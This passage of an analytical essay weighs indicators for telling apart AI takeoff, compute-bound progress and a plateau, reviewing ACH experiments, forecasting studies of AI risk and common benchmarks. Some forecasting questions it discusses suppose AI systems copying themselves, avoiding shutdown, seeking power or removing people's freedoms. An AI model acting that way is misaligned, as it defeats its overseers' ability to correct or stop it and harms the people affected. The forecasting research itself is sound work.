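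The rule for removing rows is less satisfactory. An indicator that is highly unlikely in all three scenarios would survive because it has many "unlikely" ratings, even if it were equally improbable in each. Its ratings would also be the same as those of the leaked document in the earlier example, which was highly unlikely everywhere but very diagnostic. Comparing the ratings within each row would be better than counting the low ones.

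### A matrix for the three AI scenarios

The table below scores six things an analyst might see within a year. The numbers, again invented, are her probabilities of seeing each item under each scenario. She marks an item C (consistent) under a scenario if its probability is at least 0.5 and I (inconsistent) if it is lower.

| | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI writes over 80 per cent of a leading company's code | C (0.98) | C (0.97) | C (0.93) |
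| 2. AI companies' combined revenue doubles | C (0.90) | C (0.85) | C (0.50) |
| 3. Time horizons keep doubling at their past pace | C (0.90) | C (0.90) | I (0.10) |
| 4. Algorithmic progress accelerates while research compute stays flat | C (0.50) | I (0.10) | I (0.02) |
| 5. Software improves faster at companies with more chips for experiments | I (0.40) | C (0.60) | I (0.10) |
| 6. A leading company delays a model for lack of chips | I (0.45) | C (0.60) | I (0.15) |

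The first two rows have a C in every column, so an analyst using ACH would delete them. Deleting the row on code loses almost no information. The row on revenue is more informative than its Cs suggest, because a doubling is 1.8 times as probable in a takeoff as in a plateau, and a failure to double would favour a plateau over a takeoff by 5 to 1.

Now suppose that all six things happen. In the four rows that remain, takeoff has two minuses, compute-bound progress has one and the plateau has four, so ACH, which counts every minus equally, would rank compute-bound progress first. But the acceleration in row 4 favours takeoff over compute-bound progress by 5 to 1, while rows 5 and 6 favour compute-bound progress by only 1.5 to 1 and 1.3 to 1, and row 3 favours neither. If the readings are independent given the scenario, the four rows together favour takeoff by 2.5 to 1.

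Heuer allows double minuses for strong objections, which would help here, but not when the important evidence is *for* a hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give the example of a hypothesis that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts. ACH ranks it below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction, because ACH ignores the pluses. They suspect that this rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification. A single black swan disproves "all swans are white", but a single observation rarely disproves a hypothesis about a particular event. The same is true of AI scenarios. Faster algorithmic progress would make the compute-bound scenario less likely but might not rule it out.

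The Validator's finer scale would narrow the gap in rows 5 and 6 to the difference between "could appear" and "likely". It would still rate row 4 "highly unlikely" under both compute-bound progress and a plateau, which hides the 5 to 1 ratio between them. Heuer's chapter briefly mentions a better option, which is to write in each cell the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true. This should be the normal practice for choosing AI indicators, since rough probabilities take little more effort than marks and can be multiplied.

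The grid does show at a glance that no row has a C only under the plateau. The analyst could fix this by rewriting row 3 as "time horizons stop doubling at their past pace", which has probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90. An analyst who lists things that might appear can easily forget that the signs of a plateau would mostly be things that stop.

### Experiments on whether ACH works

Cheikes and colleagues tested ACH on 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the experiment in a journal under the same title. Participants weighed three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*: careless loading of a gun, static electricity and sabotage. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured careless loading and sabotage, but by the end the evidence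 favoured static electricity.

People gave more weight to evidence that supported what they already believed, though they did not misjudge which side it supported. ACH reduced this bias only among participants without analytic experience. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, attribute this partly to the experienced group being less biased to begin with, and note that ACH did not seem to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses. With only 24 people in four groups, the result is weak evidence either way. The researchers also excluded any item they thought supported or contradicted more than one explanation, which made scoring easier but removed much of the ambiguous evidence that the matrix is supposed to expose.

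A larger experiment, which Mandel and colleagues and Dhami and colleagues analysed in separate papers, involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used the method, while the others worked however they liked. All the analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 traits was among its members. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was a Conda, 31 per cent a Dengo, 15 per cent a Bango and 8 per cent an Acanda.

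| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 80% | 19% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Took account of how diagnostic the traits were | 80% | 32% |
| Correlation between rated and true usefulness of the traits | 0.68 | 0.17 |
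| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, and random guessing would have produced an average error of 0.33. ACH therefore did not detectably improve accuracy. The many ties came partly from converting percentages to a five-point scale.

Neglecting the sizes of the tribes was a serious mistake. Multiplying the probabilities of the 12 traits shows that the man fits the Acanda slightly better than the Conda. The Conda are the right answer only because they make up 30 per cent of the population and the Acanda 5 per cent. These sizes serve as priors, and ACH has no step for including them.

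The matrix helped analysts see which evidence was useful. But in the ACH group, analysts who judged usefulness well were no more accurate than those who judged it badly, while in the other group the better judges were more accurate. The ACH group seems to have found the diagnostic rows, then lost the benefit when combining them.

Only 5 of the 25 analysts counted minuses, so that can't be the whole explanation. Another 19 added up evidence on both sides, which was arguably better than the method they were taught. But only one applied the consistency marks the same way throughout, and 9 of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. This weakens the claim that ACH leaves a reliable record of an analyst's reasoning. The comparison may also understate what a matrix can do, since 14 of the untrained analysts drew one with hypotheses across the top without being told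 to.

The last step, naming milestones, also went poorly. Eighteen analysts in the ACH group proposed 68 indicators to watch for. Dhami and colleagues judged that 22 might confirm the analyst's conclusion, 19 might count against it, and 27 could do either depending on the circumstances. About 40% of the indicators were therefore ambiguous, even though the analysts had just spent time separating diagnostic evidence from the rest.

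Later experiments have also been unfavorable to ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that Whitesmith's 2019 study found ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. It also describes an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin in which people using ACH scored two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. This error grew when the overlap was made more obvious. Anyone who gives each of ten benchmark scores its own row in the matrix should expect the same problem.

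*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) reports a trial of ACH with 191 law students, which found no bias for the method to correct. Participants preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they used ACH, and those who used it apparently failed to apply it properly.

### The defence of ACH

Supporters can cite an earlier, more favourable test by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who compared ACH with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes and colleagues call his results mixed because ACH helped analysts solve only one of his two problems.

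A stronger reply is that real intelligence work is very different from the tribe problem, because analysts rarely have exact percentages and some of their sources lie. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That doesn't quite follow, since a checklist might help most when there is too much to remember.

Karvetski and Mandel therefore tried a more realistic task. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence in each of six cases was a background check that used terms such as "likely", and claims from two informants with reliability grades. There was no correct answer, so the researchers checked whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with their own readings of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage. Its users also showed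 pseudodiagnostic weighting, which here means scoring a claim in favour of the hypothesis it names even when the source is barely more accurate than chance. These participants were not analysts and had only brief instructions, so the study only partly overcomes the objection.

One of Heuer's main claims, that ACH makes people consider explanations they would otherwise have ignored, remains largely untested because the researchers in the *Iowa*, tribe and graffiti experiments supplied the full list of hypotheses. The experiments also don't show whether a shared matrix helps colleagues find out where they disagree. Convertino and colleagues studied nine groups of three students in 2008, but all of them used ACH, so there was no comparison group.

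ACH is still the most commonly used structured technique in intelligence analysis, according to Niemoczynski (2025) in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal. He too objects to eliminating hypotheses on contrary evidence alone, and proposes a matrix that scores how well each hypothesis explains the evidence as a whole. This would count supporting evidence again, but a hypothesis can explain the evidence well and still be improbable.

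For AI scenarios, there is a good case for keeping the grid but a poor one for counting minuses. Rating each indicator under every scenario has the best experimental support, and it exposes indicators that discriminate poorly, such as the share of code written by AI. The sensitivity check is also worth keeping, because it takes little effort and people seldom do it unprompted. Analysts should replace the marks with probabilities and the count with Bayes' rule, starting from explicit priors. They can learn this fairly quickly. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study in which brief training in Bayesian reasoning raised the share who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable from 53 to 83 per cent.

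It also helps to have more than one person fill in the cells. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1, the average error fell by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted figures across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Much of that came from smoothing out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, which it could not do for random numbers. Most of the reduction in error came from the first few people, and adding a fourth brought no significant gain. Two or three analysts who fill in the matrix separately and then average their probabilities would probably do better than one analyst who follows all eight steps.

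## Asking forecasters which events would change their minds

Many people can't readily say how often a takeoff would produce a given reading. It may be easier to ask them how likely they would think a takeoff if they saw that reading. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance to a takeoff and a 20 per cent chance to algorithmic progress accelerating while compute stays flat. Seeing the acceleration would raise her probability of a takeoff to 74 per cent. She must then give about a 15 per cent chance to both happening (0.20 × 0.74), so she expects the acceleration in about half of all takeoffs. By the same arithmetic, she expects it in about 7 per cent of other futures, which makes the likelihood ratio between 6 and 7.

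The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such answers in two studies of AI risk. Both asked about a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, not about the pace of progress, but they are still the best guide here to whether people can supply these numbers and whether the numbers help identify better indicators.

### Scoring a question from three answers

Call the outcome O and the event E. Each forecaster gives a probability for O, a probability for E, and a probability for O if E happens. The probability of O if E doesn't happen follows from the other three:

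P(O if not E) = (P(O) − P(E) × P(O if E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

Both studies calculated this fourth number. Asking for it as well would take longer but would show whether a forecaster's answers fit together.

The institute's *value of information* measures how far the answer to a question should move a forecaster, on average. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability, p, is from another, q:

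KL(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

value of information = P(E) × KL(P(O if E), P(O)) + P(not E) × KL(P(O if not E), P(O))

A question's value to a forecaster can be measured by its expected information gain. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her probability of catastrophe to 28 per cent, which means that she should lower it to 15.7 per cent if it doesn't. Her expected information gain from the question is 0.015 bits, using base-2 logarithms.

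Alice's total uncertainty about the catastrophe is 0.72 bits, so the question should remove about 2 per cent of it. The studies report most results as this percentage because forecasters who are nearly certain have little uncertainty to remove. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent has only 0.011 bits, and even learning the outcome would give her no more than that on average.

### The conditional trees study

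*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this score to test a way of finding informative questions. The study interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in world population below 5,000. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that was at least 10 per cent likely and would raise that probability a lot. Supposing it had happened, they looked for a second event around 2050, and then a third around 2070. The chain of events and probabilities is a *conditional tree*. Anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions would win $1,000.

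The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. One is whether AI systems will take basic freedoms from many people in some country by 2030. Freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for over a year would count, as would keeping at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a smaller set to be rated more slowly, at about 20 minutes each. In the end the superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also took part, but each saw only a few questions, so every expert average comes from four to six people. On average the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 per cent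 and the experts at 17 per cent.

The table gives the average share of a forecaster's uncertainty that each question should remove.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems take basic freedoms from many people | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
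| Developers shut down a costly AI system for power-seeking behaviour | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts expect cheap, extinction-level pathogens fairly soon | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high and prospects for safety are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment (from the sites) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
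| Machines match human intelligence (from the sites) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

(An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the goals that people intend it to have.)

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .10). Two of the popular questions, about AI-made films and chess played by language models, scored 0.00 per cent.

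The comparison makes the interviews look somewhat better than they should. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberate search for informative questions should do better. Most of the interview questions had also passed a first round in which the same eight superforecasters helped choose them, while the comparison questions were selected mainly for popularity.

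The average interview question for 2030 would remove only about 1.2 per cent of a superforecaster's uncertainty, and some of the highest averages depend on one person's answer. The question about basic freedoms averaged 3.55 per cent largely because one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance, would respond to it by raising their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Without that answer, the question's average would be about 0.5 per cent, and the ninefold advantage would shrink to roughly sixfold. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence for the interview method than for any particular ranking of questions.

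Quick ratings were a poor filter. The question about a million deaths scored highest with the superforecasters, but it had been eliminated in the one-minute round and came back only in a later survey. Another question, about AI systems buying goods on their own, was picked at random from the bottom half. It scored almost nothing with the superforecasters but came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

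For the experts, questions about 2050 to 2070 were much more informative than questions about 2030, at 5.9 against 0.63 per cent on average (p = .043). This is discouraging for anyone who wants early signs, but unsurprising, since later events are closer to the outcome. The two groups would also react in opposite ways to the same answer to the experts' best question. If no capable and aligned system existed by 2070, the experts would be more worried, while the superforecasters would be slightly less worried, perhaps because they would conclude that nobody had managed to build a very capable system.

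Seven superforecasters also took four of the best questions and gave a probability of extinction for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, a step that most indicator lists leave out. If all four events happened, their average probability would rise to 10.7 times its starting level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that level. Multiplying the average increases for each event alone would give a factor of over 1,400, which would take the starting probability of 0.25 per cent above 100 per cent. Outliers inflate those separate averages, but the events also overlap, and forecasters can allow for the overlap only if someone asks them about combinations.

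### Looking for events that would settle a disagreement

In the other study, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were AI safety researchers and other specialists who were concerned about the risk. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they debated online, held video calls in pairs and tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

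Participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Between the start and the end, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

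Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, events that would change people's minds. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four for forecasts of about an hour. To see which would bring people together, they calculated the *value of discrimination*, which is the present disagreement between two people minus the disagreement to expect once they know the answer:

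disagreement between a and b = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if E + (1 − w) × disagreement if not E]

Here a and b are the two people's probabilities for the outcome, and w is a compromise between their probabilities for the event, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative value means the answer should increase their disagreement.

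The best question for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The middle pair, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, answered as follows.

| | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
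|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's probability of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement, in bits | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.33 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent, so the compromise is 22 per cent. The expected disagreement is therefore 1.55 bits, about 5 per cent less than now. The gap should shrink from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points.

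Even this modest narrowing arises because Yael and Blake give the finding different probabilities, and it depends on whose is right. By Yael's numbers, her later probability must average 22.9 per cent and Blake's will hardly move, so she should expect the gap to stay the same. Blake should expect it to fall to 20.9 points, because he thinks that METR will probably find nothing and that Yael will then become less worried.

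The second-best crux by median value of discrimination was whether the compute needed for top performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month before 2030. This is closer to the pace of progress than the best crux was. The median concerned participant gave it a 15 per cent chance and the median sceptic 2 per cent, and both groups saw it as a sign that AI could improve itself. It is much more extreme than the two-month halving described earlier, so it could easily fail to happen even in a takeoff.

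### Why the two sides chose different questions

The question about METR was useful to both groups, but their other top questions barely overlapped. The most informative question for sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5 per cent or more by 2030, which would remove 1.15 per cent of the median sceptic's uncertainty. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which would remove 2.43 per cent of the median concerned participant's uncertainty. The sceptics gave the alignment researchers' opinions no weight, so that question would be expected to widen the gap between the two groups by about 10 per cent.

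Questions like these reveal whom people trust, but they make poor indicators. If a forecaster says she would change her mind when her colleagues change theirs, we still need to know what would persuade the colleagues.

The groups' other choices followed from their arguments. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theory, so they wanted to know about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI systems seeking power. Concerned participants thought alignment was the main problem, so they rated a theoretical solution to it highly. They also rated a war between major powers highly.

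Some familiar indicators were useless for this purpose. The median person in each group would not change their estimate on learning that US economic growth had averaged 4 per cent or more from 2023 to 2030, or that AI had written several top-ten apps and published review articles. Much faster growth, above 15 per cent worldwide in some year before 2070, would matter a great deal to the concerned group. But of all 22 participants, ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would do neither. Some thought such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others that people had learned to control it.

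Most of the disagreement seems to concern what happens after 2030. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A sceptic who expects humans to stay in control for four more centuries has little reason to change her mind if 2030 is uneventful.

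### How far to trust the answers

People find conditional forecasts difficult, and some of their answers are impossible. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and gives an event a 20 per cent chance can't say that the risk would be 1 per cent if the event happened, because the chance of both happening would then be 0.2 per cent, which is higher than the total risk. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often made this mistake at first, and that the survey software prompted them to correct it. Rosenberg and colleagues had to discard 13 answers, or 2 per cent of the total.

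Group medians can be inconsistent even when each forecaster's own answers are consistent. In the ten-minute version of the METR question, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk was 20 per cent if METR found the dangerous abilities and 12 per cent if it didn't. Both are below the group's median starting estimate of 25 per cent, whereas a consistent individual's starting estimate would have to lie between the two. Anyone using this method should calculate each forecaster's score first and then average the scores.

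Forecasters' answers can also change direction when they think for longer. One question asked how they would change their estimate of the risk after two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised it to 37 per cent. After about an hour, the median answer was 17 per cent, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. A disaster would show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, and people who notice only one of these effects will give very different numbers from people who weigh both.

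The wording may also matter. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts in the conditional trees study would be *more* worried after AI had taken away people's freedoms, since such a shock might lead to better safeguards. The institute replied that the sample was very small, and that such an event might not prompt a useful response or might be hard to recover from.

Some early evidence suggests that forecasters may not foresee what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. But during the eight weeks, six of the eleven lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing government and public attention to AI risk. One went from 60 to 30 per cent. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the policy questions covered specific measures and the news was about a general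 change in mood.

How informative a question is also depends on the outcome of interest. One question in the study of disagreement was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 10 per cent.

By the participants' own numbers, such a solution should hardly affect their views on catastrophe. Learning the answer to the question would be expected to remove 0.29 per cent of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and none of the median sceptic's. But they had considered only whether a solution would come by 2030, and one that came years earlier could reasonably change their views more. Asking for forecasts conditional on the solution's date would have captured this difference.

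The same event would be far more informative about whether AI had reached a plateau in 2023. Scores from these studies therefore don't apply to the three scenarios, and forecasters would have to answer again with the scenarios as the outcomes. That would reduce some of the problems. The probabilities would be far above 0.1 per cent, and if the scenarios covered the next five years, researchers could ask the same people again as readings came in and compare their new probabilities with the ones they had said they would give.

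## Popular indicators that fit every scenario

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed-door meeting where people with opposing expectations for AI looked for near-term events that they would predict differently. The participants included Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. Both works had appeared that April. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people, a version of the software-driven takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Their view doesn't quite match compute-bound progress or a plateau, because it mainly concerns how slowly people adopt new technology.

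The search failed. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the two groups later wrote together for Asterisk, describes their surprise at how much their predictions for the next few years overlapped. They agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might outscore human experts on every benchmark the leading companies were then using to advertise their models. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Neither group expected "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply, before 2029. The AI 2027 team only just agreed, since three of its members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

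Someone who tracked only these shared predictions would learn little about which group was right. The most commonly cited signs of progress are likewise of little help in telling the three scenarios apart.

| Sign | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks saturate | Nearly all do | Nearly all do | Many existing ones do | Very little |
| AI writes most code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
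| Revenue grows fast | Yes | Yes | Possibly for years | A plateau from the rest, weakly |
| Data-centre spending grows | Yes | Yes | Until investors lose faith | A plateau from the rest, late |
| Executives promise transformative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least at first | Almost nothing |
| AI solves famous mathematical problems | Yes | Yes | Until the problems within reach run out | An early plateau from the rest |

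### Benchmark saturation

The two groups would interpret a saturated benchmark differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are weak evidence of the ability to do real work, since a system could fix every bug in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The AI 2027 team accepts that there is a gap between scores and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Saturation would therefore not change either group's view much.

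Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that scores can also overstate or understate an AI system's abilities. A benchmark needs precise tasks that a computer can mark, and those are also the easiest tasks to train a system on. But a system may fail a test only because a website's check for human users blocked it.

How fast scores rise is more informative. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later. This is evidence that people with different long-term views also make different short-term predictions.

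| | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%* | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%* | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

(*A new OpenAI model, o3, soon raised these to 71.7% and 24%.)

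But the results did not show which group was right. Their forecasts were about equally accurate, and although people with longer timelines did slightly better, that could be due to chance. The survey also included few sceptics, since 90 per cent of respondents expected such machines by 2040. Epoch AI also points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice.

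A change in the speed of progress is more informative still. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. This counts heavily against a plateau that had already begun. It is weaker evidence on whether progress is software-driven or compute-bound, because the acceleration came from a single advance, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Acceleration would favour a takeoff more clearly if it continued after the gains from reasoning had run out, and if companies were not adding compute at a faster rate.

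### The share of code written by AI

The share of code written by AI has little room left to rise at companies where it already exceeds 80 per cent. It also measures how much AI produces, which may have little to do with how fast the work gets done. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, mentions a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI roughly doubled their coding speed, but the AI Futures Project thinks the effect on AI research as a whole was much smaller, because researchers still had to wait for compute.

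The better indicator is *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up work, if it covers the whole research process and not just coding. High uplift would be evidence against a plateau caused by AI's failure to help with research, but it would not by itself distinguish between the other two scenarios.

### Revenue and data-centre spending

The revenue of the three companies in Epoch AI's table was almost double the median forecast. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI, but the surprise is compatible with both a takeoff and compute-bound progress, because in either scenario customers could buy far more AI than anyone expected.

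In 2026, the blogger at Second Thoughts and members of the AI 2027 team interpreted the same revenue differently. The team members treated its fast growth as direct evidence of useful capabilities. The blogger replied that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year was extremely high for such a young technology, but extremely low for systems as powerful as the benchmarks implied. Readers of the AI Futures Project blog added that generous financing could increase revenue without any gain in capability, and that competition could keep revenue low even as capability rose.

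Spending on data centres mainly shows what companies expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts put the 2026 total at roughly double that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. A company would take that risk whether it expected a takeoff or years of steady progress, and it could keep building for some time after a plateau had begun. The extra chips also make faster software progress harder to interpret, because they may be causing it.

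Revenue would be a better indicator if analysts compared what customers pay for the newest models with what they pay for year-old ones. In a plateau, the premium for the newest models should shrink because they would no longer be much better. Spending figures would be more useful if they showed how much new capacity goes to research experiments and how much to serving customers.

### What executives say

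Some AI companies have said they will automate AI research and achieve superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Company leaders have reason to make such claims in all three scenarios, because they need to raise money and recruit staff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's report on the workshop, notes that companies may also share information selectively to support a story that attracts investors. Even an honest executive might not recognise the start of a plateau.

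An admission that hurts the speaker is much more informative. Suppose the chance that a leading company will tell its shareholders within a year that its new models have stopped improving is 1 per cent in a takeoff, 2 per cent under compute-bound progress and 20 per cent in a plateau (these numbers are invented). Such an announcement would favour a plateau over compute-bound progress by 10 to 1. Actions that lose a company money can be informative too. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would lose sales, which makes most sense if the model's research is worth more than the lost revenue, though safety concerns might also explain the delayed release.

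### Famous mathematical problems

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Fortune (2026) reports that two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had made slow progress for most of a year, then advanced rapidly from mid-August with help from several AI models. Buckmaster compared the moment to the 1997 match in which a computer first beat the world chess champion.

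Results like these count strongly against an early plateau. Suppose the chance of AI helping to solve a problem this hard by the end of 2026 was 30 per cent in a takeoff, 25 per cent under compute-bound progress and 0.1 per cent if capabilities had stopped improving in early 2025. The solution would favour compute-bound progress over the early plateau by 250 to 1, but a takeoff over compute-bound progress by only 1.2 to 1. Better algorithms, larger training runs and more computing time per problem could each have made the solution possible.

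The solution is not evidence against a later plateau. More solutions in 2027 would not rule one out either, because mathematicians could spend years applying existing models to problems nobody had tried them on. It would help to choose a list of open problems in advance and give each new model the same computing budget. If new models kept solving problems that older ones could not, a plateau would become unlikely. If the compute needed to solve problems of similar difficulty also fell much faster than before, that would favour a takeoff over compute-bound progress. The list would need to be replaced regularly, since later models can learn from published solutions.

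Both groups in Asterisk thought that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Given the mathematical results, that now looks too cautious, at least for mathematics. Because both groups made the prediction, its failure favours the AI 2027 team only to the extent that they were less sure of it.

### Grading a whole scenario

An analyst can also compare a whole set of predictions with what happened. In February 2026, AI Futures Project did this for the predictions about 2025 in *AI 2027*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50 per cent means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65 per cent.

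| | Pace relative to *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Overall, averaging the categories | 58–66% |
| Overall, averaging the 15 individual predictions | 75% (median 84%) |
| Revenue and company valuation together | 80% |
| Valuation alone | 44% |
| Uplift in AI software research | 17% |

The choice of average matters because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging the categories reduces compute's influence. But either average can hide the score for uplift, which matters most to the central claim of *AI 2027* because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. Growing revenue, better benchmark scores and new data centres would also occur under compute-bound progress.

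The AI 2027 team objected when the blogger at Second Thoughts drew attention to the uplift score. They had since concluded that uplift in early 2025 was lower than they thought when they wrote the scenario, and said it had risen about as fast as they expected from that lower starting point. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose they expected uplift to rise from 1.30 to 1.60 and now estimate it at 1.35. Measured from 1.30, it has made 17 per cent of the expected progress. But if it actually started at 1.05, it has risen by the full 0.30 they expected.

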